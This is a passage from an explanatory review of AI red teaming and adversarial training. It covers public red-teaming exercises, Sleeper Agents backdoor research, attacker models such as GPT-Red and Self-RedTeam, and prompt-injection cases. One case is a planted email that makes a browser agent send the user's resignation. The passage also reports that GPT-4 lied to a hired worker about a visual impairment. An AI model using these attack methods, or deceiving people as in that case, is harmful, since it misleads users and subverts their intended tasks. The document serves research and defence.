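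CSET therefore proposed testing a model with and without its safeguards. Suppose the protected version gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests. If the unprotected version gives harmful answers to 90, including the same 5, the safeguards stopped 85 of 90, or 94%. If the unprotected version gives harmful answers to only 8, again including the same 5, they stopped 3 of 8, or 38%. The protected version's attack success rate is 5% in both cases, but in the second the model mostly lacked the ability to do harm.

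Another proposal was to count how many edits a refused prompt needs before a chatbot complies. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit. If a harmful request gets past the old version after 10 edits and past the new version only after 200, the new safeguards are probably better. The count would make versions comparable, but a high count doesn't always mean that an attack was difficult, because pasting in a long standard jailbreak makes thousands of edits with little effort.

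Because a company decides which harms to look for and whom to hire as testers, it may miss harms it didn't expect. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues for public exercises partly for this reason. It treats red teaming as a branch of testing and evaluation, and describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024.

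The first, a pilot with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models fail in particular roles. A meal planner was not supposed to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser was not supposed to make factual errors, and a guide to films and television was not supposed to reveal spoilers. Telling someone how a film ends is a failure only because of the model's role, so a judge would need to know the role to count it as one.

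The organisers drew the team for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Over three days, the team attacked office software from four companies and assessed whether NIST's Generative AI Profile was a useful guide to the risks. The third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. It produced data for new benchmarks, so the failures became tests for other models. If a developer trained on those prompts, a good benchmark score would mean much less.

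### How much a red team should examine

The most familiar kind of AI red teaming is writing prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. In 2023 CSET compared it to stress-testing software and warned that it concentrates on harmful outputs and neglects attackers who might steal the model or data the model can access. It also leaves out AI systems that don't take written instructions. A law that required "red teaming" without defining it would let each company choose its own version, and a company with few security experts would probably choose a cheap one.

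CSET's 2025 analysis added that even a thorough test of a model can miss failures in the product around it. An assistant might exchange data with a search engine and a weather service, and a weakness may appear only when they interact. The risk that a language model will help a hacker also depends on the hacker's skill and the network under attack, which a test of the model alone can't reproduce. The argument for testing only the model is mainly practical, since testers have limited time and one model is a manageable target.

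Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, raise a more fundamental objection. They think red teaming was originally a way for an organisation to question its own plans, and that AI companies have reduced it to hunting for flaws in finished models, when the worst decision may already have been made. They want red teams at every stage from the first idea to the system's retirement, and want them to include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system is used, as well as engineers.

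In a hypothetical example not taken from Majumdar and colleagues, a hospital plans a chatbot to advise patients on whether to come in. A conventional red team would try to get dangerous advice out of the finished chatbot. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team ask at the start whether the hospital needs a chatbot, and who might suffer if it works as designed. Later the team would ask whether anyone would notice if the advice slowly got worse, and what will happen to patients who depend on the chatbot when the hospital switches it off.

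Developers can train only on the conventional red team's findings. If the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, they can add a corrected answer to the training data. Changing the training data wouldn't address the finding that nobody at the hospital is responsible for monitoring the chatbot.

Majumdar and colleagues insist that red teaming lead to repairs. An organisation should record each problem, rank it by risk, fix what it decides to fix, and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. Otherwise, they argue, the exercise is only for show. In their view, repair is part of red teaming, but retraining is just one kind of repair.

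Their case is strongest when the problem is a system's design, because testing prompts can't reveal that a system shouldn't exist. But their approach expands "red teaming" to cover most of what a careful organisation does anyway, which makes it harder for a regulator to check that anyone has done it. They acknowledge that the approach needs much more coordination between departments and that the tools for it don't exist yet.

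Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also want red teams to attack whole systems, but propose doing so by treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. Real attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it, so a team that tests only one of the two imitates them poorly.

A review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming found that all the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing the terms of the exercise beforehand, scanning the system for weak points, or breaking into its ordinary software. The two groups could learn from each other. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, because a researcher who attacks a freely available model on their own computer has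 no client to agree terms with, and professional red teams often can't publish what they do.

Cyber red teams also have established procedures for telling the right people about a flaw before the public learns of it. This is harder for AI because, as Sinha and colleagues note, many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. They recommend reporting such a weakness as a general class, recording each working attack separately, and building the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. An email assistant, for instance, could require the user's approval before it forwards anything, so that a prompt injection that worked on the model would do less damage.

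Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own reporting centres and its own rules for rewarding people who find flaws. On this view, forcing cybersecurity practices onto AI while the technology is changing fast could hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software, and that security teams have already adapted to the internet and cloud computing.

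That answer is convincing for theft and prompt injection, but less so for harms that can occur without an attacker, such as a chatbot giving a lonely teenager bad advice. Sinha and colleagues include such harms and recommend consulting psychologists about them, yet they also call imitating an adversary the defining feature of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues reject that definition and complain that security teams turned a collaborative exercise into a purely adversarial one. They disagree partly about whether a test with no imagined adversary should be called red teaming, as the 2023 executive order would have allowed.

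### Practitioners' definitions

People who build tests for language models don't agree on a definition of red teaming either. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who had created or reused collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, while the other two, who had backgrounds in language processing, saw it as detecting unacceptable content.

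The two groups measure success differently. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are hateful, and a detector flags 50 replies, of which 40 really are hateful. Someone searching for attacks would report an attack success rate of 8%. Someone building a detector would combine its precision (40 of 50, or 80%) with its recall (40 of 80, or 50%) in the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

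The 8% and the 0.62 are results for the chatbot and the detector, respectively. Both could appear in a paper on "red teaming", but a lower number would be better in one case and worse in the other.

One participant had collected forum posts in which users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot, and presented this as a study of manual red teaming. Those users weren't working on behalf of the chatbot's owner, so the standard security definition would exclude them, though the owner could still learn from their posts where the chatbot fails.

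Some practitioners wanted to go beyond testing. One said that his team really cared about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming and was looking for methods that could find and fix them at scale. He still treated repair as a separate step that followed red teaming. Another had taken up red teaming to check whether models met the requirements of the EU's AI Act, a purpose for which measurement is valuable even if the tester never changes the model.

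Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, mostly through public datasets and papers. Of the 22 they interviewed, only 3 worked in industry and 15 were PhD students. The interviews are decent evidence of how academic researchers use the term, but not of what it means inside AI companies, where the red team may work near the people who train the model. Nineteen of the participants concentrated on single prompts, so most of their tests would miss a failure that develops over a long conversation.

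### When the target is a safety method

A red team can also attack the methods that developers use to make models safe. In 2024 Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, began leading its Alignment Stress-Testing team. Its job is to look for ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail, and to demonstrate those failures by experiment. Other staff test whether a model has become too dangerous to release without further precautions, and Hubinger's team examines whether those tests would catch the danger.

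The team grew out of an experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers deliberately gave language models hidden bad behaviour and then applied standard safety training. They found that the training did not remove the behaviour.

Adding the failures to the training data cannot correct this. The researchers knew what triggered the behaviour, so they could have trained each model to behave well when the trigger appeared, but that would only have repaired a model they had broken on purpose. Developers would still have had no way to remove bad behaviour whose trigger they didn't know, so someone has to invent a better method.

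The new method can also overfit. If researchers keep adjusting it until it works on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, it may work only on those models. Hubinger thought these models were still worth using for development, but he wanted to hold back other, more natural examples of deceptive models as a stronger test. This is much like a developer keeping some attack prompts out of training, except that each test case is an entire model.

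Red teams can attack a proposal before anyone has built anything. AISafety.info's *How is red teaming used in AI alignment?* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, worked on getting an AI to report what it knows. One researcher proposes a solution, another thinks of a case where it would fail, and the first revises the proposal. They continue until one of them gives up. This process resembles adversarial training, except that a person does the improving and what they improve is an argument.

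ARC also red teamed GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, but the purpose was to inform a decision about release. An early version hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a visual impairment. ARC had prompted the model to hire someone, but according to AISafety.info, the model appears to have come up with the lie itself. ARC still judged the model safe enough to release, because it couldn't copy itself and survive independently. The red teaming would have informed that decision even if nobody had trained on the transcript.

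### Texts that equate the terms

AISafety.info, an explainer site run by specialists and volunteers, nevertheless treats the two terms as synonyms elsewhere. Its page *What is adversarial training?* defines adversarial training as pitting two or more models against each other, and adds that the technique "is also called 'red teaming'". That definition excludes much of both adversarial training and red teaming. Mądry and colleagues used an algorithm as the adversary, most of Redwood's attackers were people, and ARC's researchers criticised each other's ideas.

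The entry also gives generative adversarial networks as an early example, in which one network produces artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This competition makes the images more realistic. Researchers call this adversarial training, but in a different sense, because it aims to produce convincing images rather than to make a model resist attack.

As a result, the site's descriptions of particular experiments are confusing. AISafety.info's *How does DeepMind do adversarial training?* describes work by Perez and colleagues, who didn't retrain their chatbot. *How does Redwood Research do adversarial training?* says that unsafe stories became training examples for the story-writing model, but Redwood retrained only the classifier.

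Other reference pages blur the terms in less obvious ways. LessWrong's forum page *Adversarial Training* gives no definition, and it lists Redwood's injury project alongside Shlegeris's essay, which treats red teaming as a source of evidence. Someone who learned the term from that list could easily mistake any adversarial search for adversarial training.

The case for merging the terms is stronger when the attacker is a model. Envisioning's glossary entry *Automated Red-Teaming* (2026) calls automated red teaming "an adversarial training task" between an attacker model and one or more defenders. The attacker does learn, but it can train for weeks against a defender that never changes. The defender becomes safer only if its developers train it too, or use the successful attacks to fix it in some other way.

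## 2024 to 2026: AI attackers trained to harden other models

A trained attacker helps train a defender only if it finds many different failures. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 tended to repeat one successful question, which would have taught a defender little. OpenAI worked on this problem in 2024. By 2026 it was training its products on an attacker's attacks, and it used about as much computation to train the attacker as for a major stage of training the products.

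OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming as using "people or AI" to explore a new system's potential risks in a structured way, so a model can red team without human help. OpenAI wanted to use the resulting attacks both to evaluate models and to make them safer, so red teaming in this sense may or may not be followed by training.

### Rewarding an attacker for variety

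*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the attack into two steps. First, a language model produces thousands of goals, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime. It generates some from scratch and derives others from requests that human red teamers made in earlier work. It also writes a criterion for each goal to judge whether the target's reply achieves that goal. Reinforcement learning then trains a second model, the attacker, to write prompts that achieve the goals. In the experiments, an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5 attacked the more capable GPT-4 Turbo.

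The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward for an attempt is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

- $R_{\text{success}}$ is the judge's estimate that the attack worked.
- $R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt, and is higher when the attack stays close to a sample attack for that goal.
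- $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies from the second attempt onwards, and is higher when the attack differs from all the earlier ones.
- $R_{\text{length}}$ is lower for long prompts, because an attacker can easily make its prompts look different by padding them.

Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't get a high reward if it scores poorly on any of them. With no length penalty, a later attack that scores 0.9 for success but 0.1 for diversity gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.25.

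Beutel and colleagues wanted to reward new tactics rather than familiar ones applied to different crimes. They turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, removed the part that reflects the goal, and compared what was left. Two prompts that use the same kind of story to ask about different crimes then count as similar.

On jailbreaks the method gave up some success for more variety:

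| Attacker | Attack success rate | Diversity score (higher is more varied) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A model without attack training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning in the style of Perez and colleagues | 96% | 0.02 |
| The full method of Beutel and colleagues | 79% | 0.14 |

The 79% is less impressive than it looks because it counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation model classed as unsafe, whatever the attacker's goal was. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the assigned goal, the success rate was only about 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to ignore its assigned goal and get any harmful reply from GPT-4 Turbo. On prompt injections, where an attack counted as successful only if it met the goal's own criterion, the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for a model without attack training. Beutel and colleagues also warned that an attacker may learn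 to fool the judge instead of finding weaknesses in the defender.

Beutel and colleagues did not retrain GPT-4 Turbo in the study. They called another group's method, which alternated red teaming with training on the results, "closer to adversarial training". They thought developers could and should add such training to any red teaming method.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues combined the two in Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025 and describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026). A single language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The attacker rewrites a request, trying to disguise the harm if the request is harmful and to make it look suspicious if it is innocent. The defender then answers, and a separate judge model decides whether the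 prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

The defender earns a reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It earns a further reward for refusing a harmful request or answering an innocent one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the reverse, so it can also win by tricking the defender into refusing an innocent question. A defender that refused everything would do badly in this game. *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, classes Self-RedTeam as "red-teaming", although the procedure also trains the defender. In the usage of Beutel and colleagues it would be closer to adversarial training. (The *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) overview has evidently grown since its first edition, as it covers work from 2025.)

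Liu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect safety from this kind of training. Their simplified game has the objective

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,\big],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the strategies of attacker and defender, $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt, and $y_D$ is the defender's reply. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem is that a defender in such an equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. The proof assumes the contrary and derives a contradiction:

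1. Suppose some prompt still gets an unsafe reply.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender's average reward to −1. In an equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the average is −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything. Refusals are safe, so its average reward would be at least 0.
4. The defender could therefore do better by changing its strategy, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

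The proof is short because it assumes a lot. "Safe" means that the judge model classifies the reply as safe, so the theorem does not protect against the judge's mistakes. The attacker must be free to send any prompt, and training must reach an equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that it will, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve.

Step 3 has a further difficulty, because the real training discourages refusals of innocent questions. Liu and colleagues treat this as a limit on which strategies the defender may use, and argue that the theorem still applies. But the limit rules out the defender that refuses everything, which the proof uses for comparison. The proof would need another defender that is safe on every prompt and still answers innocent questions. Assuming that one exists is much like Christiano's assumption that a safe policy exists.

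The results are encouraging but mixed. A 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 74.2% of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection before the training and 37.2% after it. The same model trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, did so for 50.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The headline claim of a reduction of up to 95% appears to come from a test of plain harmful requests, on which a Llama model's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

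Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations. On one Llama model, latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful replies but cut the share of innocent requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, while Self-RedTeam kept that share at about 95%.

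### A stronger attacker and a narrower one

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used separate models for attacker and defender. They first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between ten training steps for the attacker and ten for the defender. When the attacker had no head start, the defender soon won almost every round, because turning away weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Neither model then had much to learn from.

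The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes. The first three columns of numbers give the attack success rate on public collections of attacks, and the last gives the share of innocent but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Innocent requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
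| Trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, which is some evidence for Christiano's view that the adversary should be strong, but that defender also refused more innocent requests. The advantage on DAN is too small to mean much, since repeated runs with the larger attacker varied by several percentage points.

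The defenders improved less on DAN, a collection of prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona without rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests during training, which gave the defenders little practice against anything else. They tried two known ways to make a model's choice of words less predictable, but one was hard to tune and helped only slightly, and the other left the attacker's main strategy unchanged. They suggested rewarding new strategies directly, as Beutel and colleagues had done, or training the attacker against a varied group of defenders.

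The comparison also includes Self-RedTeam, using another group's measurements. Its defender improved substantially on WildJailbreak, from 85.9% to 41.1%, but very little on HarmBench, from 18.8% to 16.8%. Self-RedTeam's starting requests came from WildJailbreak, so the defender may have learned more about that collection than about attacks in general.

### From experiments to a product

OpenAI had already used an AI attacker to train ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent that reads web pages and emails and can click and type for the user. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can attempt a prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker trained through reinforcement learning to write these injections. Before submitting an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record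 of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then used this record to revise the draft.

OpenAI's own attacker knew more than a criminal would, because it could see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent further on attacks it could not yet resist, and in December 2025 announced that all Atlas users had the new version. It also used the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

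In this case, red teaming and adversarial training were two stages of one process, and OpenAI used a separate term for each. The announcement gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI expected that prompt injection, like online scams, would never be fully solved.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

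A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change. GPT-Red can change either one tool response that the defender receives, such as a search result, or a few files without special privileges. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It has no access to the defender's weights, but can query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often how likely the defender was to produce each word fragment. A real attacker would rarely get that much information.

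During training, GPT-Red and a group of defenders repeat these seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It picks a place where GPT-Red may insert text and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender delete a directory. It also gives GPT-Red the information that the threat model allows.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the practice runs.
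4. The program checks that the attack and the task are legitimate. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
6. The program calculates the rewards, checking whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric. Suppose a user asks the defender to summarise ten emails, and GPT-Red controls the text of one. GPT-Red wins if the defender follows the injected instruction, and the defender wins if it ignores the instruction and summarises the emails. If the defender notices something suspicious and gives up, neither wins, so the defender can't earn a high reward by refusing to work. For direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions,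 the rewards are often symmetric, so one side's success is the other's failure.

The practice runs in step 3 help considerably. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with a fixed number of queries succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each query than when each attempt was independent.

### Rules for the attacker and a group of defenders

The check in step 4 serves the same purpose as Christiano's plausibility condition. Without it, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no outsider could change, such as how the search tool works. Programs and language models check, for instance, each attack's length or whether it has the format of a real tool response. For jailbreaks, they also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation, because a successful attack of that kind would give the user no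 new information.

Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective after looking at examples, but they give no error rate. Their examples show that an attacker can still exploit a badly designed test. Some trained attackers sent innocent requests whose natural answers broke the literal wording of a rule, and the scoring program counted these answers as failures by the defender. Training on such cases would teach the defender about the program's quirks, a problem Beutel and colleagues had warned about.

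When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender in early experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Microsoft's had. They found that using a group of defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then took the attacks it had found for one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many were specific to their original target.

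They also ran a smaller controlled experiment to test whether the defender benefits when the attacker keeps learning. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could practise on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This is better evidence for self-play than the record of OpenAI's products, which differ from one another in many other ways.

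### Comparison with the 2016 game

GPT-Red's training closely resembles the game between A and B that Christiano called an example of adversarial training. In both, an attacker chooses some of what the defender observes, a judge rules out unfair attacks, and both sides learn from the results. The differences are mostly in how much the attacker controls and what the developers require before they stop:

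| | Christiano's game | GPT-Red's self-play |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Everything the agent observes | Usually one tool response or a few files |
| Who judges | For strong systems, people with AI help | Programs and language models |
| What the defender learns from | The games it loses | Its successes and failures, including whether it finished the user's task |
| Condition for moving on | N games in a row without a catastrophe | No required run of successful defences |

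The missing condition is the most important difference. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although some of GPT-Red's attacks still succeeded against it. This is reasonable for prompt injections if other safeguards limit the damage, but it would not meet Christiano's standard for failures that must never happen.

GPT-Red completed its own training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker that had developed its skills through self-play against other defenders. OpenAI had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in the same way for several earlier models.

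OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to evaluate GPT-5.6. To keep the two uses separate, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some sets of tasks out of training entirely, including all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. It had evidently learned to resist more than the specific attacks in its training data, though many of the stronger attacks still worked.

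### GPT-Red against human red teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a prompt injection contest from late 2025, in which human red teamers had attacked AI agents in prepared scenarios. The researchers removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios and goals.

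The comparison doesn't show how much better GPT-Red is at attacking, because the conditions may have differed. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on the defender before submitting them. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement gives the number of attempts behind the human figure. This could matter a great deal. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 13 attempts is

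$$1 - 0.87^{13} \approx 84\%.$$

This is only an illustration, since repeated attempts at the same scenario are rarely independent. But it shows that repeated attempts alone can raise the lower success rate to the higher one.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without access to the defender, and much better when it had the same access as GPT-Red. GPT-Red still had a higher success rate for the same number of queries, so its training added something beyond the chance to practise against the defender.

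In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. They did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that sets prices and orders stock for a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider would not normally have a simulation that matched the real system so closely, but the test shows that the attacks can work outside the training program.

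Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything. The contest supplied the scenarios and goals, and people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or develop over several turns. That doesn't show that people are better at these, but it makes the 84% a poor guide to how well GPT-Red would do at them.

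Relying on people alone would also leave gaps, since OpenAI's earlier attacker for Atlas had found strategies that did not appear in the company's human red teaming campaign. OpenAI planned to keep using human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red.

In some fields, people also have to judge the results. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that as models become more capable, people need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. An AI attacker doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse by producing far more answers than experts have time to read.

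### How much more robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI published several measures of the improvement, all from its own tests. They are easy to confuse because they cover different attacks:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One-sixth as many failures | GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, compared with its best released model four months earlier |
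| 0.05% | The share of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections that succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Below 4% | GPT-Red's average success per attempt against GPT-5.6 in the recreated contest, with attacks hidden in outside content |
| No successes | The old human attacks from the contest, replayed against GPT-5.6 |

The first result is a ratio, so it doesn't indicate how many failures remain. A fall from 30% to 5% and a fall from 0.3% to 0.05% are both sixfold. The last one involves attacks written against older models, and the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. (The automatic judge did record one success, but a person who checked it found that the judge was wrong.)

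The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of "stronger" prompt injections at about 3.8%, which fits the figure of below 4% from the recreated contest. This rate is much lower than the 84% for GPT-5.1, but the two numbers measure different things. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded, and the lower figure is an average over individual attempts. A persistent attacker benefits from the difference. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

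$$1 - 0.962^{100} \approx 98\%.$$

The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in scenarios where a model is weak. Still, The Decoder notes that many attacks would get through if someone made hundreds or thousands of attempts. Wallace and colleagues add that their test overstates the danger in one respect, because it leaves out the safeguards around the model in a finished product.

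It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in other ways, and some of those predecessors had also trained on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red. The clearest case is a class of attacks, discovered by one of the early versions, that imitate the defender's own reasoning. These succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which had no training of this kind, and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

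A model can also become harder to attack because it has lost general abilities or started refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this and reported neither problem. If that is right, GPT-5.6 avoided the drawback that Microsoft's defender showed after training against a stronger attacker.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety guardrails because they found that one with guardrails might refuse to red-team. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same behaviour in reasoning models, which often recognised that the task was adversarial and censored themselves. One 9-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 0% on a standard set of harmful goals. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the attack. The model stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps and eventually reached a success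 rate of 79%.

A model needs more than willingness to be a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, allowing each one prompt per goal. The original model and a version with its safety training removed each succeeded on about 23% of the goals, while a version trained to attack succeeded on 79%. The researchers concluded that developers have to train a model specifically to exploit a defender's weaknesses.

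OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model, trained to carry out requests without the usual refusals, as the attacker in its experiment on practice runs and as the starting point for its controlled self-play experiments. GPT-Red itself started from GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to keep it honest and good at following instructions.

The published tests of GPT-Red don't show whether it is the aligned adversary Christiano wanted. They count only the successful attacks it submits, so they would not reveal a weakness it found but withheld.

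OpenAI's main precaution is to keep GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it releases, so that criminals can't use it. Self-RedTeam does not allow this separation because the attacker and the defender are the same model. Anyone who has the defender's weights could try giving the model the attacker's instructions.

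## 2025 to 2026: why a better red team may not give better training

Some researchers treat it as an open question whether the red team that breaks a model most often also supplies the best training data. It would if red teaming and adversarial training were the same activity, and developers could then choose an attacker by its success rate and train on whatever it found. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to attack towards any goal stated in plain language. The paper leaves for later work whether the model's successful attacks help train a defender.

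He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested the assumption on AI agents that face prompt injections. They compared two attackers, and in most of their tests, training against the one that succeeded more often produced the weaker defence.

### Purple teaming

An attacker that learns through reinforcement learning makes thousands of attempts before it becomes good. Researchers who only want to evaluate a model discard these attempts, keep the finished attacker, and measure how often it succeeds on new tasks. Developers who want to train a model keep every successful attack from the run, including the early ones. He and colleagues call this workflow purple teaming because it combines a red team's attacks with the defensive work of a blue team, which in their case is a training algorithm.

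In cybersecurity, purple teaming means people working together. A European Commission regulation (2025) on testing financial firms' defences defines it as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes how this fits into a test. A red team first attacks the firm for at least twelve weeks without the blue team's knowledge. Within ten weeks of the attack ending, the two teams review the weaknesses it exposed, anything the red team couldn't test, and what each side might have done differently. Their conclusions go into a plan for repairs. The teams may cooperate earlier only as a last resort, for instance if the blue team has discovered the test and it can't otherwise continue.

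The ECB insists that purple teaming does not replace the secret attack. A bank therefore has an independent test result before the two sides start to cooperate. In the machine learning version, the defender trains on the red team's attacks, so developers need a separate test afterwards.

The term was used in machine learning before He and colleagues adopted it. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) has a purple team work with the red and blue teams to keep models robust, which is close to the term's meaning in security. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) uses the term for a cycle of attacking a model, fine-tuning it on the successful attacks, and attacking again.

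### Two attackers and 40 tasks

He et al. compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each was trained on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a set of simulated jobs for AI agents. A task pairs a user's request with a harmful action that the attacker tries to make the agent take. Against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks in about 16,000 attempts. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282 successful attacks in about 32,000 attempts.

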